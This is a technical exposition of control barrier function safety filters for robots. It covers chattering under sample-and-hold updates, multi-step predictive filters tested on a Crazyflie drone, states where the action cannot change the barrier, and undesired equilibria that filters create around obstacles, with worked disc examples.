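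Blending the two controllers avoids the jump by executing a weighted average of their actions, with more weight on the backup as the agent nears the edge. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two actions may cancel each other out or create unintended rest points, and that blended systems are hard to prove safe.

Jäger and colleagues chose a Simplex design partly because they consider barrier filters prone to chattering, whereas Borquez and colleagues recommend barrier-type filters partly because switching causes chattering. The two positions are compatible because the continuity results apply to an ideal barrier filter, while Jäger and colleagues are concerned with filters running on real machines. Computing time also mattered to them. The decision module in their robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

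### Holding an action between updates

A filter that holds each action for a time Δt certifies it only for the moment the action is computed (Brunke et al., 2024). The state changes during the interval, so by the end the same action may no longer meet the barrier condition.

The wall example shows what can follow. Let the controller propose a speed of 1 and let α = 10. At each update the filter executes

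u = min(1, 10h)

and by the next update the distance to the wall is h − Δt·u. Start the point at x = 0.05. (From x = 0, steps of 0.25 would happen to land exactly on the wall, where the point would stay.) For all three step lengths in the table, the point is at h = 0.2 when t = 0.75. The table gives h at the next seven updates.

| Δt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
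| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | −0.025 | 0.013 | −0.006 | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | −0.050 | 0.075 | −0.113 | 0.169 | −0.081 | 0.122 | −0.128 |

With the shortest step, the point approaches the wall smoothly. With a step of 0.15, it switches sides of the wall at every update, but each swing is half as large as the last. With a step of 0.25, the alternation never stops. The point is beyond the wall after every second update, by up to 0.15, and the swings vary irregularly in size.

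While the filter is active, each update multiplies h by 1 − αΔt. This factor is 0.5 for the shortest step, so h shrinks without changing sign. For the middle step it is −0.5, so h alternates in sign as it shrinks. For the longest step it is −1.5, so h alternates in sign and grows until the controller's top speed of 1 limits the swings. In general, h approaches zero smoothly if αΔt is at most 1, and alternates in sign but still shrinks if αΔt is between 1 and 2.

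The worst crossing occurs when the point is at h = 1/α. The filter still permits full speed there, so the point ends the step at 1/α − Δt. That is 0.15 beyond the wall for the longest step and 0.05 for the middle one. (The run in the table crossed by only 0.025 with the middle step because it did not land on h = 0.1.)

A high gain keeps the error from an unmodelled drift small, but with an update interval of 0.25, any gain above 4 makes the point overshoot. Enforcing a margin of 0.15 would stop the point from crossing the wall, but the alternation would continue with the same amplitude, 0.15 further from the wall. Lowering the gain to 4 or less removes both the crossings and the alternation.

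Brunke and colleagues described chattering in 2024 as frequent switching between an active and an inactive filter, but counting those switches can miss it. In the example with the middle step, the filter is active at every update after h = 0.2, because 10h is always below 1, yet the executed velocity keeps changing sign. The input-rate norm would detect these changes.

More elaborate systems behave similarly. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports simulations in which slow sampling led to violations, while fast enough sampling, with extra robustness near the edge, kept the system in its original safe set. It also tests a filter that updates when a trigger condition requires it instead of at fixed times, which kept the system safe and allowed less conservative sampling.

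Another option is to write the barrier condition for the state at the next update. This is as easy as before in the wall example, but for most machines the next state depends on the action in a complicated way. The filter's problem is then no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve in real time. Many engineers therefore keep the continuous-time condition and try to update quickly.

### Looking only one step ahead

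Predictive filters are designed in discrete time, so they do not have this mismatch. They can still chatter, because the usual objective minimizes only the correction to the next action. The filter therefore passes proposed actions unchanged for as long as it can, makes a large correction at the last moment, and accepts the next proposal as soon as the system is safe again.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the objective to cover the next M steps:

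minimize Σ w(j) ‖k(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², with j running from 0 to M − 1

Here uⱼ is the action that the filter plans for step j, k(xⱼ) is the action the controller would propose there, and the weights w(j) fall by 15 percent per step. With M = 1, this is the standard objective. Because the formula squares the corrections, minimizing it favours several small ones over a single large one. If safety requires a total correction of 1 over two steps, waiting and then correcting by 1 gives an objective value of 1 (ignoring the weights), while two corrections of 0.5 give 0.5. The constraints do not change, so the new filter keeps the safety guarantee of the old one.

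The filter has to estimate what the controller will propose later, so it simulates the controller on the model. This works for a neural network that the filter can run, but not for a human pilot.

The simulations used a cart that balances a pole while following a moving reference. The one-step filter chattered even with a very accurate model, so model error was not the cause. Looking further ahead reduced the input-rate norm by up to 73 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent. It also increased computing time, by about 7 percent for two steps and 60 percent for ten.

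The main test used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The controller's target path swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre and below half a metre per second. The filter ran 25 times a second for 497 steps, or about 20 seconds. The table gives averages over five flights with each filter, along with the figure for the unfiltered controller. The "smoothed" filter looks one step ahead but also penalizes every change in the input over the next ten steps.

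| Filter | Input-rate norm | Largest correction (m) | Overall size of corrections (m) | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 2.96 | 76 |
| One step, smoothed | 15.86 | 0.44 | 2.67 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.21 | 0.45 | 2.89 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.69 | 0.42 | 2.51 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 2.03 | 194 |

The one-step filter made the input-rate norm almost twelve times as high as it was without a filter. A filter that looked ten steps ahead cut the norm by about 80 percent and reduced the drone's swings near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Some chattering probably remained, since the norm was still more than twice the unfiltered figure. The ten-step filter intervened at 194 steps, compared with 76 for the one-step filter, but its corrections were smaller. Ranking filters by how rarely they intervene would therefore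 have put the one-step filter first, although it chattered most.

Another remedy is to penalize every change in the input, as an earlier filter for miniature racing cars did. On the drone, this reduced the chattering, but the filter changed 299 of the 497 actions and still left a higher input-rate norm than the five-step filter. The penalty applies even far from any limit. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave the simulated cart a fast but entirely safe reference, the one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene, while the smoothed filter pulled the cart well off its path. Quick movements are the right behaviour for some tasks, and there is no safety reason to suppress them when they are safe.

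All these remedies change the filter and leave the controller as it is. Training a policy with the filter in place can also reduce chattering, as a later section describes.

### States where the action cannot change h

The barrier condition restricts the action u only through the product b·u, so where b = 0 the filter passes whatever the controller proposes, even at the edge of the safe set.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) shows that many ordinary designs contain such states. For example, suppose a cart's state consists of its position and velocity, and its action is its acceleration, which directly changes only the velocity. If the safe set is bounded and has a smooth edge, the edge runs parallel to the velocity axis at the state with the largest position. A small change in velocity there does not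 change h to first order, so b = 0.

If the action enters the model through a constant matrix B, then b = Bᵀ∇h. If the action cannot push directly in some direction of the state space, the state in the safe set that lies furthest in that direction is on the edge, and ∇h there is parallel to that direction, so b = 0. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) proves this for linear systems with convex safe sets. Brunke and colleagues repeat the argument for every surface on which h is constant, so states with b = 0 run through the interior of the set as well. For the cart with an elliptical safe set, these states form a line across the set. The point at the wall has no such states, because its action is its velocity and can move it in every direction of its one-dimensional state space.

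Even the ideal filter can be discontinuous at a state where the barrier condition holds only with equality. Alyaseen and colleagues give the example of a cart with position x, velocity v and barrier function h = 1 − x² − v², whose controller proposes no acceleration. Arbitrarily close to the state x = 1, v = 0, the smallest safe correction is zero at some states and close to 1 at others. This is consistent with the continuity result for strict barrier functions, which does not cover the equality case. Changing the gain, or choosing another barrier function for the same safe set, does not remove the discontinuity, because the points of discontinuity on the set's boundary depend only on the set. If the effect of the action also shrinks with the square of the velocity, the correction grows without limit near x = 1, v = 0.

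Holding each action constant for a time step makes the switching worse. Brunke and colleagues analyze a cart at rest at the leftmost state of an elliptical safe set while the controller keeps pushing left. For h = 1 − x² − 2v² and a proposed acceleration of −1, their formula gives h = −3Δt² after one step. The action has no first-order effect on h at this state (b = 0), but the edge of the set is curved, so a step along its tangent leaves the set. Once the cart moves away from this state, b is no longer zero and the filter can act again. The correction has length −η/‖b‖, so it may be very large while b is still small. It brings the cart back, the next proposal passes and the cycle repeats.

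In a 2024 simulation by Brunke and colleagues, based on a linear quadrotor model, the controller proposed a constant input of −0.1. Although the filter updated every millisecond, the executed input swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

The 2024 paper tested several remedies. One steers the filter toward a known safe backup action as b approaches zero. This stopped the chattering and the violations. However, if the backup action does not move the system out of the region where b is small, the filter will use that action forever. Another remedy rotates the safe set so that the system settles at a state where b is not small. The designer must then check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier function.

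The 2025 paper develops a third idea, which is to describe the safe set with two barrier functions instead of one. The safe set consists of the states where both functions are at least zero, and the filter must satisfy each function's condition. The designer picks functions whose problem states do not overlap inside the set, so that at every state there, at least one condition can restrict the action.

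In the simulated cart example, the single function was h = 1 − x² − 2v², which has b = 0 wherever the cart is at rest. Two functions defining larger ellipses replaced it, one centred at a velocity of −1.27 and the other at 1.33. The ellipses' problem states have those velocities, so they lie outside the original set, where speeds are below 0.71. The ellipses overlap in a lens inside the original set, with corners near v = 0, so the argument about smooth edges no longer applies. Little space is lost at rest, where the cart can still use positions from about −0.96 to 0.99, compared with −1 to 1 before.

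The controller always proposed an acceleration of −1, within limits of −2 and 2, and the filters updated 10,000 times a second. Even at that rate, the single-function filter chattered and left the safe set, while the two-function filter did neither. Brunke and colleagues also derive an update interval short enough to guarantee safety between updates. Their proof bounds how far the state can move while the filter holds an action, then shrinks the safe set to allow for that movement. At 10,000 updates a second, the required shrinkage was less than 0.001 in units of h. At 100 updates a second, the shrunken sets left the filter with no permissible action. Without the shrinkage, the two-function filter lost the guarantee but performed nearly as well at 100 updates a second as at 10,000.

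Brunke and colleagues then flew a quadrotor with a filter that updated 60 times a second and a controller that tracked an unsafe path. The barrier functions depended on height and vertical speed. With one function, the commands and the flight path oscillated, and the drone left the safe set. With two, it stayed inside and kept further from the edge than the simulated cart had, a difference they attribute to the choice of gain function. They compared trajectories but gave no failure rates over repeated flights, so the test shows that the remedy can work on a real machine but not how reliably.

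## How a filter creates a stable stopping point short of the goal

A chattering machine keeps moving, but a filter can also bring a machine to a complete stop short of its goal, even with a steady action, an exact model and no sensor noise. Faster updates don't prevent this, because it happens even with an ideal filter.

### Stopping points and what resembles them

An undesired equilibrium is a rest point of the filtered system other than the goal. A deadlock is an event during a run in which the machine stands still short of its goal while the filter keeps cancelling the motion the controller commands.

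Whether an undesired equilibrium causes deadlocks in practice depends on its region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. If the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, the system converges to it from every nearby state, so a machine nudged slightly away will return. If it is a saddle, it attracts along some directions and repels along others. In the plane, the starting states that lead to a saddle form a curve, which Mestres and colleagues note has zero area, so a machine that starts at a random state will almost surely not converge to the saddle.

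A blocked path can produce the same logs of speed and correction as a deadlock. This happens in the wall example with the goal at x = 2, where the wall closes off the goal, so no safe controller could do better. One can tell the two cases apart by using a path planner to search for a safe route. The theorems in this area assume that the goal lies inside the safe set, which excludes the wall example.

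A slow approach is easier to recognize because the proposed speed shrinks along with the actual speed, as happens when the goal is on the wall. In a deadlock, only the actual speed goes to zero.

### Programs that also contain a stability constraint

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a popular way of combining safety and progress in one optimization. Engineers had already used it for adaptive cruise control and walking robots. It has no nominal controller. Instead, the designer supplies a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and such that some action can always reduce it. The program is

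minimize ‖u‖² + qw² subject to V̇ ≤ −γ(V) + w and ḣ ≥ −αh

The function γ sets how fast V should fall, w is the shortfall from that target, and q sets how heavily that shortfall is penalized. The barrier condition is strict, but the stability condition has to be soft because the two can conflict, and if both were strict, no action would then be permissible.

Reis and his co-authors proved that this program can add rest points to the system and that some of them are asymptotically stable. Even a simple system can have a stable one, as in their example, where the action is the velocity and the only obstacle is a disc.

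The soft constraint can also create rest points far from any obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, give an example in which a robot drifts away from its goal at a speed equal to its distance from it, so that ẋ = x + u. They choose V = ½‖x‖² and γ(V) = V. Away from obstacles, the program picks an action u = −λx that pulls the robot toward the goal, and it raises λ until further effort costs more than it saves. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives λ = qw. The robot is at rest when λ = 1, because the pull then just cancels the drift. At that point V̇ = 0, so w = V = ½‖x‖², and the condition λ = qw becomes

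1 = ½q‖x‖², or ‖x‖ = √(2/q)

The robot therefore settles on a circle around the goal, with a radius of 1.41 when q = 1 and 0.14 when q = 100. Increasing q shrinks the circle but never removes it. The circle results from the trade-off between effort and progress, not from the barrier condition.

In the simulations by Tan and Dimarogonas, all paths but one ended near the goal in this way. The other stopped at (0, 6), directly behind a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4). The barrier condition does create that stopping point, and raising q doesn't remove it.

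Mestres and colleagues prove that when a filter corrects a nominal controller and has no Lyapunov constraint, it can add rest points only on the edge of the safe set.

### Where a plain filter can add a rest point

The proof uses the formula for the correction. Let F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x) be the nominal velocity, the rate of change of the state if the filter does nothing. Suppose that the nominal controller brings the system to the goal from every state, that F is zero only at the goal, and that h is a strict CBF. Let x* be a rest point of the filtered system other than the goal.

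The filter must be active at x*. If it were inactive, the system would move at the nominal velocity F(x*), which isn't zero.

An active filter meets the barrier condition with equality, so ḣ = −αh. At a rest point nothing changes, so ḣ = 0 and therefore

h(x*) = 0

Hence x* lies on the edge of the safe set.

The correction there is v = −ηb/‖b‖², with η < 0 and b = gᵀ∇h. It has to cancel the nominal velocity completely, which means F + gv = 0. Writing δ for η/‖b‖², this becomes

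F(x*) = δ g(x*)g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*), with δ < 0

The converse also holds. Suppose a state on the edge satisfies this equation with a negative δ. Multiplying both sides by ∇hᵀ gives ∇h·F = δ‖b‖². Because the CBF is strict, b is nonzero there, so ∇h·F is negative. On the edge, η equals ∇h·F, so η is also negative and the filter is active. Its correction is −δb, which adds −δgb to the velocity and brings it to zero. The two equations therefore identify every undesired equilibrium of the plain filter.

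When the action is the velocity, the condition means that the system can rest wherever the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle, opposite to the gradient ∇h. The nominal velocity has no sideways component there, so removing the part that leads into the obstacle leaves a velocity of zero.

On the far side of an obstacle, the nominal velocity may be perpendicular to the edge but point away from the obstacle. In that case δ is positive, so the filter is inactive and the system keeps moving.

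The term αh vanishes on the edge, so the gain α doesn't appear in the condition, and changing the gain neither adds nor removes rest points. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems*, also computed how the filtered system behaves close to such a point when the matrix ggᵀ is constant. In one direction, the system always approaches the point at the rate α, as the barrier condition requires. The rates in all other directions don't depend on α, and they determine whether the point is stable.

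### The disc example

Return to the point in the plane, with its goal at the origin and a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) in the way. This time, let the nominal controller be

k(x) = (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂)

with positive k₁ and k₂. Without an obstacle, this brings the point to the goal from anywhere, since each coordinate shrinks to zero at its own rate. If the rates are equal, the point travels in a straight line. If k₂ is larger, it first removes most of its vertical offset and then moves along the horizontal axis.

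At a rest point, the nominal velocity must point straight at the centre of the disc. For some positive number μ,

k₁x₁ = μ(x₁ − 2) and k₂x₂ = μx₂

If x₂ = 0, the two candidates on the edge are (1, 0) and (3, 0). At (1, 0) the first equation gives μ = −k₁, which is negative, so the point there is free to leave for the goal. At (3, 0) it gives μ = 3k₁, which is positive, so (3, 0) is an undesired equilibrium for any choice of rates.

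If x₂ is not zero, the second equation gives μ = k₂, and the first then gives

x₁ = 2k₂/(k₂ − k₁)

A point with this x₁ can lie on the disc's edge, off the axis, only if x₁ is within 1 of the disc's centre. The distance is 2k₁/|k₂ − k₁|, which is below 1 exactly when k₂ is more than three times k₁. (If k₂ is smaller than k₁, the distance always exceeds 2.) When k₂ > 3k₁, two more rest points appear, one above the axis and one below.

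With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the only undesired equilibrium is (3, 0). With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, (3, 0) is still an undesired equilibrium, and there are two more at x₁ = 12/5 = 2.4 and x₂ = ±√(1 − 0.4²) ≈ ±0.92.

### Motion along the edge

To see which of these points attract, describe a position on the edge by its angle θ around the disc's centre, so that x = (2 + cos θ, sin θ). The far side (3, 0) is at θ = 0, and the side nearest the goal is at θ = 180°. On the edge, an active filter removes the part of the velocity that leads into the disc and leaves the part along the edge alone. That part is the product of the nominal velocity with the direction (−sin θ, cos θ):

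k₁(2 + cos θ) sin θ − k₂ sin θ cos θ

Because the disc has radius 1, this is also the rate at which the angle changes. Collecting terms gives

θ̇ = sin θ · [2k₁ − (k₂ − k₁) cos θ]

Near θ = 0, where sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, this becomes

θ̇ ≈ (3k₁ − k₂)θ

A small sideways offset grows if k₂/k₁ is below 3 and shrinks if it is above 3. Perpendicular to the edge, the point always approaches (3, 0) at the rate α. Hence (3, 0) is a saddle in the first case and asymptotically stable in the second. When the ratio is exactly 3, the linear term vanishes, and the full formula shows that offsets still grow, though very slowly.

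In 3k₁ − k₂, the first term comes from the filter and the second from the controller. Suppose the point is at (3, y), with y small. The controller proposes a vertical velocity of −k₂y, back toward the axis. The filter pushes outward with a strength of about 3k₁. Because the disc's surface is tilted there, this push has a vertical component of 3k₁y, which tends to move the point away from the axis and around the disc. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the net vertical velocity is −y + 3y = 2y, and the point escapes. If k₂ is raised to 6, the velocity is −6y + 3y = −3y, and the point returns to the axis.

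The side points are always saddles. For k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, the formula is θ̇ = sin θ · (2 − 5 cos θ), which is zero at cos θ = 0.4, or about 66° on either side of the axis. Between these angles, the point slides back to (3, 0). Beyond them, it slides toward the goal's side until the filter releases it at about 156°. The saddles mark the ends of the stretch of edge from which the point slides into the trap. The table shows how this stretch grows with k₂ when k₁ = 1.

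| k₂ | Undesired equilibria | Growth rate of a small offset at (3, 0) | Share of the edge that drains into (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | +2 | none but the point itself |
| 2 | (3, 0) | +1 | none but the point itself |
| 4 | (3, 0), (2.67, ±0.75) | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | (3, 0), (2.4, ±0.92) | −3 | 37% |
| 11 | (3, 0), (2.2, ±0.98) | −8 | 44% |

For a disc of radius r centred on the horizontal axis at a distance d from the goal, the same calculation gives a threshold of k₂/k₁ = 1 + d/r. A large obstacle close to the goal therefore becomes a trap at a smaller difference between the rates. This agrees with Mestres and colleagues' general classification for discs, which gives one stable point and two saddles above the threshold.

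Which rate is larger also matters. With k₁ = 6 and k₂ = 1, a small offset at (3, 0) grows at a rate of 17, so there is no trap. The controller corrects vertical offsets slowly, so it does little to oppose the deflection.

Even the harmless case can cause a delay. With equal rates of 1, a point on the edge with an offset of 0.001 radians takes about 4.1 time units to slide round to 120°, where the filter releases it. Each thousandfold reduction in the offset adds about 3.5 time units. In a short test, this delay could look like a deadlock, but any noise in the system would shorten it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a single unstable rest point as the best one can expect when the safe set has a hole in it.

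### Which starts lead to the trap

The region of attraction extends far beyond the disc's edge. The filter's correction always points directly away from the disc's centre, so even at a distance it doesn't affect how fast the point moves around the disc. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, the point's angle from the axis shrinks whenever x₁ is above 2.4, whether or not the filter is active. The point escapes only if it crosses to the left of x₁ = 2.4 before losing too much of its vertical offset.

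A point that starts at (4, 10) never reaches the goal, whatever the gain. The controller closes the vertical distance six times as fast as the horizontal one, so the point comes down in front of the disc and stops at (3, 0). This happens even though the straight line from the start to the goal misses the disc by a wide margin.

Reis and colleagues simulated the same effect with rates of 6 and 1 and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), which is the example above rotated by 90 degrees and enlarged by half. A trajectory starting at (4, 4), which they describe as far from the obstacle, never reached the goal.

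In the coordinates used here, that start is at about (2.67, 2.67), close enough to the line at 2.4 for the gain to affect the outcome. With α = 1, a plain filter slows the point's approach so early that the controller has time to remove the vertical offset, and the point ends in the trap. With α = 10, the point arrives sooner, touches the edge beyond the saddle and gets round. Raising the gain can therefore keep some starts from ending in the trap, but it can't remove the trap or make it unstable.

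The boundary between the starts that fail and those that succeed consists of the two curves that lead into the saddles.

### Why two sound parts produce a trap

Each part of the loop works as designed. The nominal controller, on its own, reaches the goal from every state. The filter keeps the point out of the disc and changes each proposal as little as possible. Tan and Dimarogonas attribute the difficulty to modular design, in which engineers build the safety and stability parts independently, so the two can conflict.

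The conflict in the disc example is visible in the controller's Lyapunov function:

V = ½(k₁x₁² + k₂x₂²)

The nominal velocity is the negative gradient of V, so it points straight down the slope of V. The filter removes at most the part of this velocity that leads into the disc, and the remaining motion either lowers V or leaves it unchanged.

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, however, V has to rise before the point can reach the goal. V is 4.5 at (3, 0), rises to 5.4 at the two saddles, and then falls to 0.5 at (1, 0), on the goal's side of the disc. Any safe route out of the trap has to pass through states where V is at least 5.4. Without the disc, the point could move straight to the goal while V fell steadily from 4.5 to zero, but the disc makes (3, 0) a local minimum of V among the safe states.

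With equal rates, V is half the squared distance to the goal. The point on the edge farthest from the goal is (3, 0), so V falls in both directions from there, and even the smallest offset starts the agent moving along the edge.

Reis and colleagues state this as a condition on curvature. At a rest point on the edge, the gradients of V and h are parallel, so the edge touches the curve on which V is constant. The rest point is stable if the curve of constant V bends more sharply there than the edge does. At (3, 0) the curve of constant V has a curvature of k₂/(3k₁) and the disc has a curvature of 1, which again gives the threshold of 3. (Their theorem requires the corresponding inequality in all directions, but their proof uses it only along the edge, and their own example satisfies it only there.)

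The condition also explains why a dent in an obstacle can trap the point even when the controller heads straight for the goal. Mestres and colleagues give the example of a peanut-shaped obstacle whose waist faces the approaching point. The edge there bends toward the point, so the outward push no longer deflects it around the obstacle, and the waist is a stable rest point even though both rates are equal.

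Once the point has stopped, nothing in the loop changes. At (3, 0), with k₁ = 1, the controller proposes a velocity of (−3, 0) and the filter adds (3, 0). The point stays where it is, so the proposal and the correction stay the same too. The controller doesn't record that the point has failed to move, and the filter has no information about the goal apart from the proposal. A sideways step would be safe, but the controller doesn't propose one, and the filter doesn't add one because that would make its correction longer. If a disturbance pushes the point along the edge, the point returns to (3, 0) as long as it was not pushed as far as a saddle.

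A filter can create a stable stopping point even when there is no obstacle to go around. In another example by Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), with the goal inside it at the origin. The agent could move safely to the goal in a straight line from any safe state. The nominal controller is stable, but from some states it first moves the agent away from the goal before bringing it back. From (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, this detour runs through states that the filter forbids. The controller proposes a velocity of (9, 3) there, which points straight out of the safe set and away from the goal. The filter cancels all of it, and (3, 3) is an asymptotically stable rest point.

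## Which stopping points can be removed by design

In the disc example, the trap at (3, 0) becomes a saddle if the controller's vertical rate k₂ is less than three times its horizontal rate k₁, but no choice of rates removes the rest point. A designer can also change the barrier function, the gain, the weights in the filter's objective, or the optimization itself, though some of these changes don't affect where the system can stop. If the safe set surrounds an obstacle, no smooth controller can bring the system to its goal from every starting point.

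### Changing the barrier function or the gain

Many barrier functions describe the same safe set. For instance, multiplying h by a positive function leaves the set where h ≥ 0 unchanged. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) prove in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* that every strict CBF for a given safe set produces the same undesired equilibria.

On the edge, the gradients of any two such functions point the same way, because both are perpendicular to the edge and point into the safe set. They differ only in length, which cancels in the formula for the correction. Chen and his co-authors simulated the disc example with rates of 1 and 5, using the usual h and the alternative (‖x − (5, 1)‖² + 1)h. At (3, 0), the extra factor is 6. The usual h has gradient (2, 0) and η = −6, so the correction is 6·(2, 0)/4 = (3, 0). The alternative has gradient (12, 0) and η = −36, so the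 correction is also 36·(12, 0)/144 = (3, 0).

Stability depends on how the system moves both on the edge and near it, where the two filters can differ. Chen and colleagues show that stability still carries over within a broad class of barrier functions. The class contains the functions a designer can build from h by multiplying it by a smooth positive function or passing it through a smooth increasing one, any number of times. At a rest point, small disturbances grow or shrink at the same rates for any two members of the class, except for one rate that equals the gain, which sets how fast the system approaches the edge. In the simulated example, small offsets along the edge at (3, 0) shrink at a rate of 2 with either function and any gain. Choosing a different barrier function from this class therefore can't turn the trap into a saddle.

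The gain can change how many starts end in the trap. Raising it from 1 to 10 enlarged the set of starts from which the point reached the goal with the usual h, but shrank that set with the alternative function. At a gain of 10 the two functions gave almost the same result, probably because the filter then acts only close to the edge, where they agree. There is no general rule about the direction of the effect, so a designer who wants to use the gain to shrink a trap's region of attraction has to simulate the particular system.

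Some designs adapt the gain while the system runs. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, describe one that uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict how long the system would be deadlocked and sets the gain to keep that time short. Adapting the gain may steer a run away from a trap, but the independence result means it can't free a system that has already stopped on the edge.

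### How many rest points there must be

Mestres and colleagues count the undesired equilibria of systems with two state variables. They assume that the CBF is strict, the goal is inside the safe set, and every undesired equilibrium is either asymptotically stable or a saddle. If the unsafe region is one bounded piece, such as a single obstacle, there is one more saddle than stable points, so the total number of undesired equilibria is odd.

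The proof uses the curves of starting states that lead to the saddles. Because the gain doesn't affect stability, it can be set high enough that every run in the region considered stays bounded and none cycles. The safe region surrounds the obstacle like a ring, and with s saddles, the curves cut the ring into s pieces. No run can cross a curve, and each piece contains exactly one stable point, to which its runs converge. One of these points is the goal, so the other s − 1 are undesired. Together with the s saddles, they make 2s − 1 undesired equilibria.

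This holds in the disc example, where (3, 0) is stable for k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5 and has a saddle on either side, at (2.5, ±0.87). When k₂ is at most three times k₁, (3, 0) is itself a saddle and is the only undesired equilibrium.

The number of undesired equilibria is odd, so at least one always exists. This is because the set of starting points from which a smooth system converges to a single stable point can't have a hole, but the safe set around an obstacle has one. Tan and Dimarogonas cite this topological obstruction to explain why no smooth design can give convergence from every starting point in their disc example.

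If instead the safe set is bounded and in one piece, the number of undesired equilibria is even, with as many saddles as stable points. Here the s curves cut a region without a hole into s + 1 pieces. One piece belongs to the goal, which leaves s undesired stable points. For example, in the safe disc of radius √10 from the previous section, the stable rest point at (3, 3) is paired with a saddle at about (3.16, 2.12).

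Zero is an even number, so a bounded safe set may have no undesired equilibria at all. Mestres and colleagues give two cases in which this is certain:

- The safe set consists of all states where the controller's Lyapunov function V is below some value. The controller always lowers V, so it never tries to leave the set and the filter never intervenes.
- The system is linear with two state variables and a single action, and every ray from the goal crosses the edge of the safe set exactly once. The set need not be convex, and one of their examples has three lobes. No linear controller that stabilizes the goal, and no gain, then produces an undesired equilibrium.

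A designer who is free to choose the boundary can use the first of these cases to rule out deadlock, but doing so forbids some safe states. This option isn't available when a physical obstacle fixes part of the boundary.

The counts don't apply when rest points form a continuous line. Mestres and colleagues construct a system with one action in which part of the safe set's edge is flat. Every point on the segment from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0) is then an undesired equilibrium, whichever stabilizing linear controller the designer uses.

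### Whether a lone saddle matters

A single saddle is the best result available around one obstacle. Almost no starting point leads exactly to it, so with a gain high enough to prevent cycling, almost every bounded run reaches the goal, though it may do so slowly, as the previous section showed.

With k₁ = k₂ = 1, a point on the edge of the disc at a small angle φ from the saddle moves according to

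φ̇ = 2 sin φ

Integrating from a starting angle φ₀ gives the time until the filter lets go at 120°:

T = ½ ln(tan 60° / tan(φ₀/2)) ≈ ½ ln(3.46/φ₀)

The time is about 1.8 units from 0.1 radians and about 7.5 units from 0.000001 radians. If the controller's rates are 0.1 per second, these times are about 18 and 75 seconds.

Long delays are rare if the point is equally likely to reach the edge anywhere in the 240° where the filter acts. Half of the runs then get clear within 0.55 time units, and only about 0.4 percent take more than 3. But a controller that heads straight for its goal drives the system to the saddle whenever the start, the centre of the obstacle and the goal lie on one line. The system then stays there forever in a simulation without noise, like the single path in Tan and Dimarogonas's plots that stopped directly behind the obstacle.

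Noise usually pushes the system away from a saddle point, so a lone saddle is mainly a problem for tasks with a deadline. A stable rest point, however, can hold the system indefinitely.

### What the published remedies remove

The main remedies for a single agent differ in which rest points they remove and in what they require.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Lyapunov function (Reis and colleagues, 2020) | rest points on the edge | full control over every state variable, a convex barrier function, and a program that always has a solution |
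| Nominal controller inside the Lyapunov program (Tan and Dimarogonas) | rest points inside the safe set other than the goal, and those on the edge where b = 0 | a Lyapunov function and a controller that lowers it |
| Joint tuning of controller and filter (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | stable rest points, in three simulated examples | a linear system, a linear controller and many simulated runs |
| Online adaptation of the gain | no rest points, but it may keep runs away from them | a learned predictor of deadlock |
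| Mapping obstacles to balls | stable rest points at several nonconvex obstacles | a suitable transformation of the state |

### Tuning the controller and the filter together

The independence result holds for fixed weights in the filter's objective. Changing the weights can remove a trap even if the controller stays the same. In the disc example with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, a small vertical offset at (3, 0) shrinks at a rate of 3, because the controller pulls toward the axis at a rate of 6 while the filter pushes away from it at a rate of 3. If the objective gives squared vertical corrections a third of their usual weight, the filter makes three times as large a vertical correction for the same horizontal one. Its push away from the axis rises to 9, so the offset grows at a rate of 9 − 6 = 3 and the trap becomes a saddle.

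Chen and colleagues (2026) use policy optimization to search for such settings automatically. They adjust the controller's feedback matrix, the filter's weights and the gain, but not the barrier function. At each step they simulate the filtered system from 512 starting points and score each run by its final squared distance from the goal, plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated along the way. They then change the settings in the direction that lowers the average score. Extra constraints keep the unfiltered controller stable throughout the search, so stopping early still yields a controller that works without the filter.

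They tested the method on a point in the plane whose action is its velocity:

- In a bounded safe disc, the initial design had one stable undesired equilibrium and one unstable one. After training, they observed neither.
- Around a single circular obstacle, the initial design had a stable rest point on the edge. After training, the paths suggested one unstable rest point, the minimum that the counting result allows.
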